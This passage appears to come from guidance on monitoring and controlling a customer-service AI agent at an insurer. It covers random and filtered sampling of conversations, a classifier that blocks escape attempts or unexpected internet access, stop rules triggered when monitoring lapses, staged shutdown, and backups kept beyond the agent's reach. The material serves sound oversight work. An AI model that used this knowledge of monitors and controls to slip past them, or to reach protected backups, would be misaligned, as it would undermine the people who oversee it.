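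If the insurer's staff can read 1,000 conversations a month, it might choose 700 with the filter and 300 at random. The filtered ones will contain most of the failures that staff find. The random ones are meant to reveal kinds of failure the filter wasn't designed to catch, and they give a fair estimate of the overall rate. If staff found no failures in a year's 3,600 random conversations, they could put an upper limit of about one in 1,200 on that rate, provided the agent hadn't changed during the year.

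Besides its monthly stop rule for wrong deadlines, the insurer needs rules that software can apply immediately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks whether a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The insurer could do the same whenever the agent tries to pay a claim a second time.

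A lapse in monitoring should also trigger a stop. If staff haven't read June's sample by 10 July, the agent should lose its power to make payments until they have. Otherwise, a busy department will cut the reading first, and the number of known failures will fall. Raising a limit should require the same signatures as the original release, so that no one can loosen the standard gradually.

The insurer can shut the agent down in stages. It can first make staff approve each payment, then restrict the agent to simple questions, and return to fully manual work only if those steps fail. If it has kept 15 of the 55 people needed to handle every conversation, they can handle about 13,600 a month, so it should decide beforehand which customers they serve first. When it practices switching to manual work each year, it should also practice restoring a backup kept where the agent can't reach it.

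After the agent is stopped, someone has to search the old logs for the same failure and contact affected customers, most of whom won't know that anything went wrong. The insurer should test the repaired agent on new conversations before letting it resume, and someone other than the person who first approved it should sign off on the second release.
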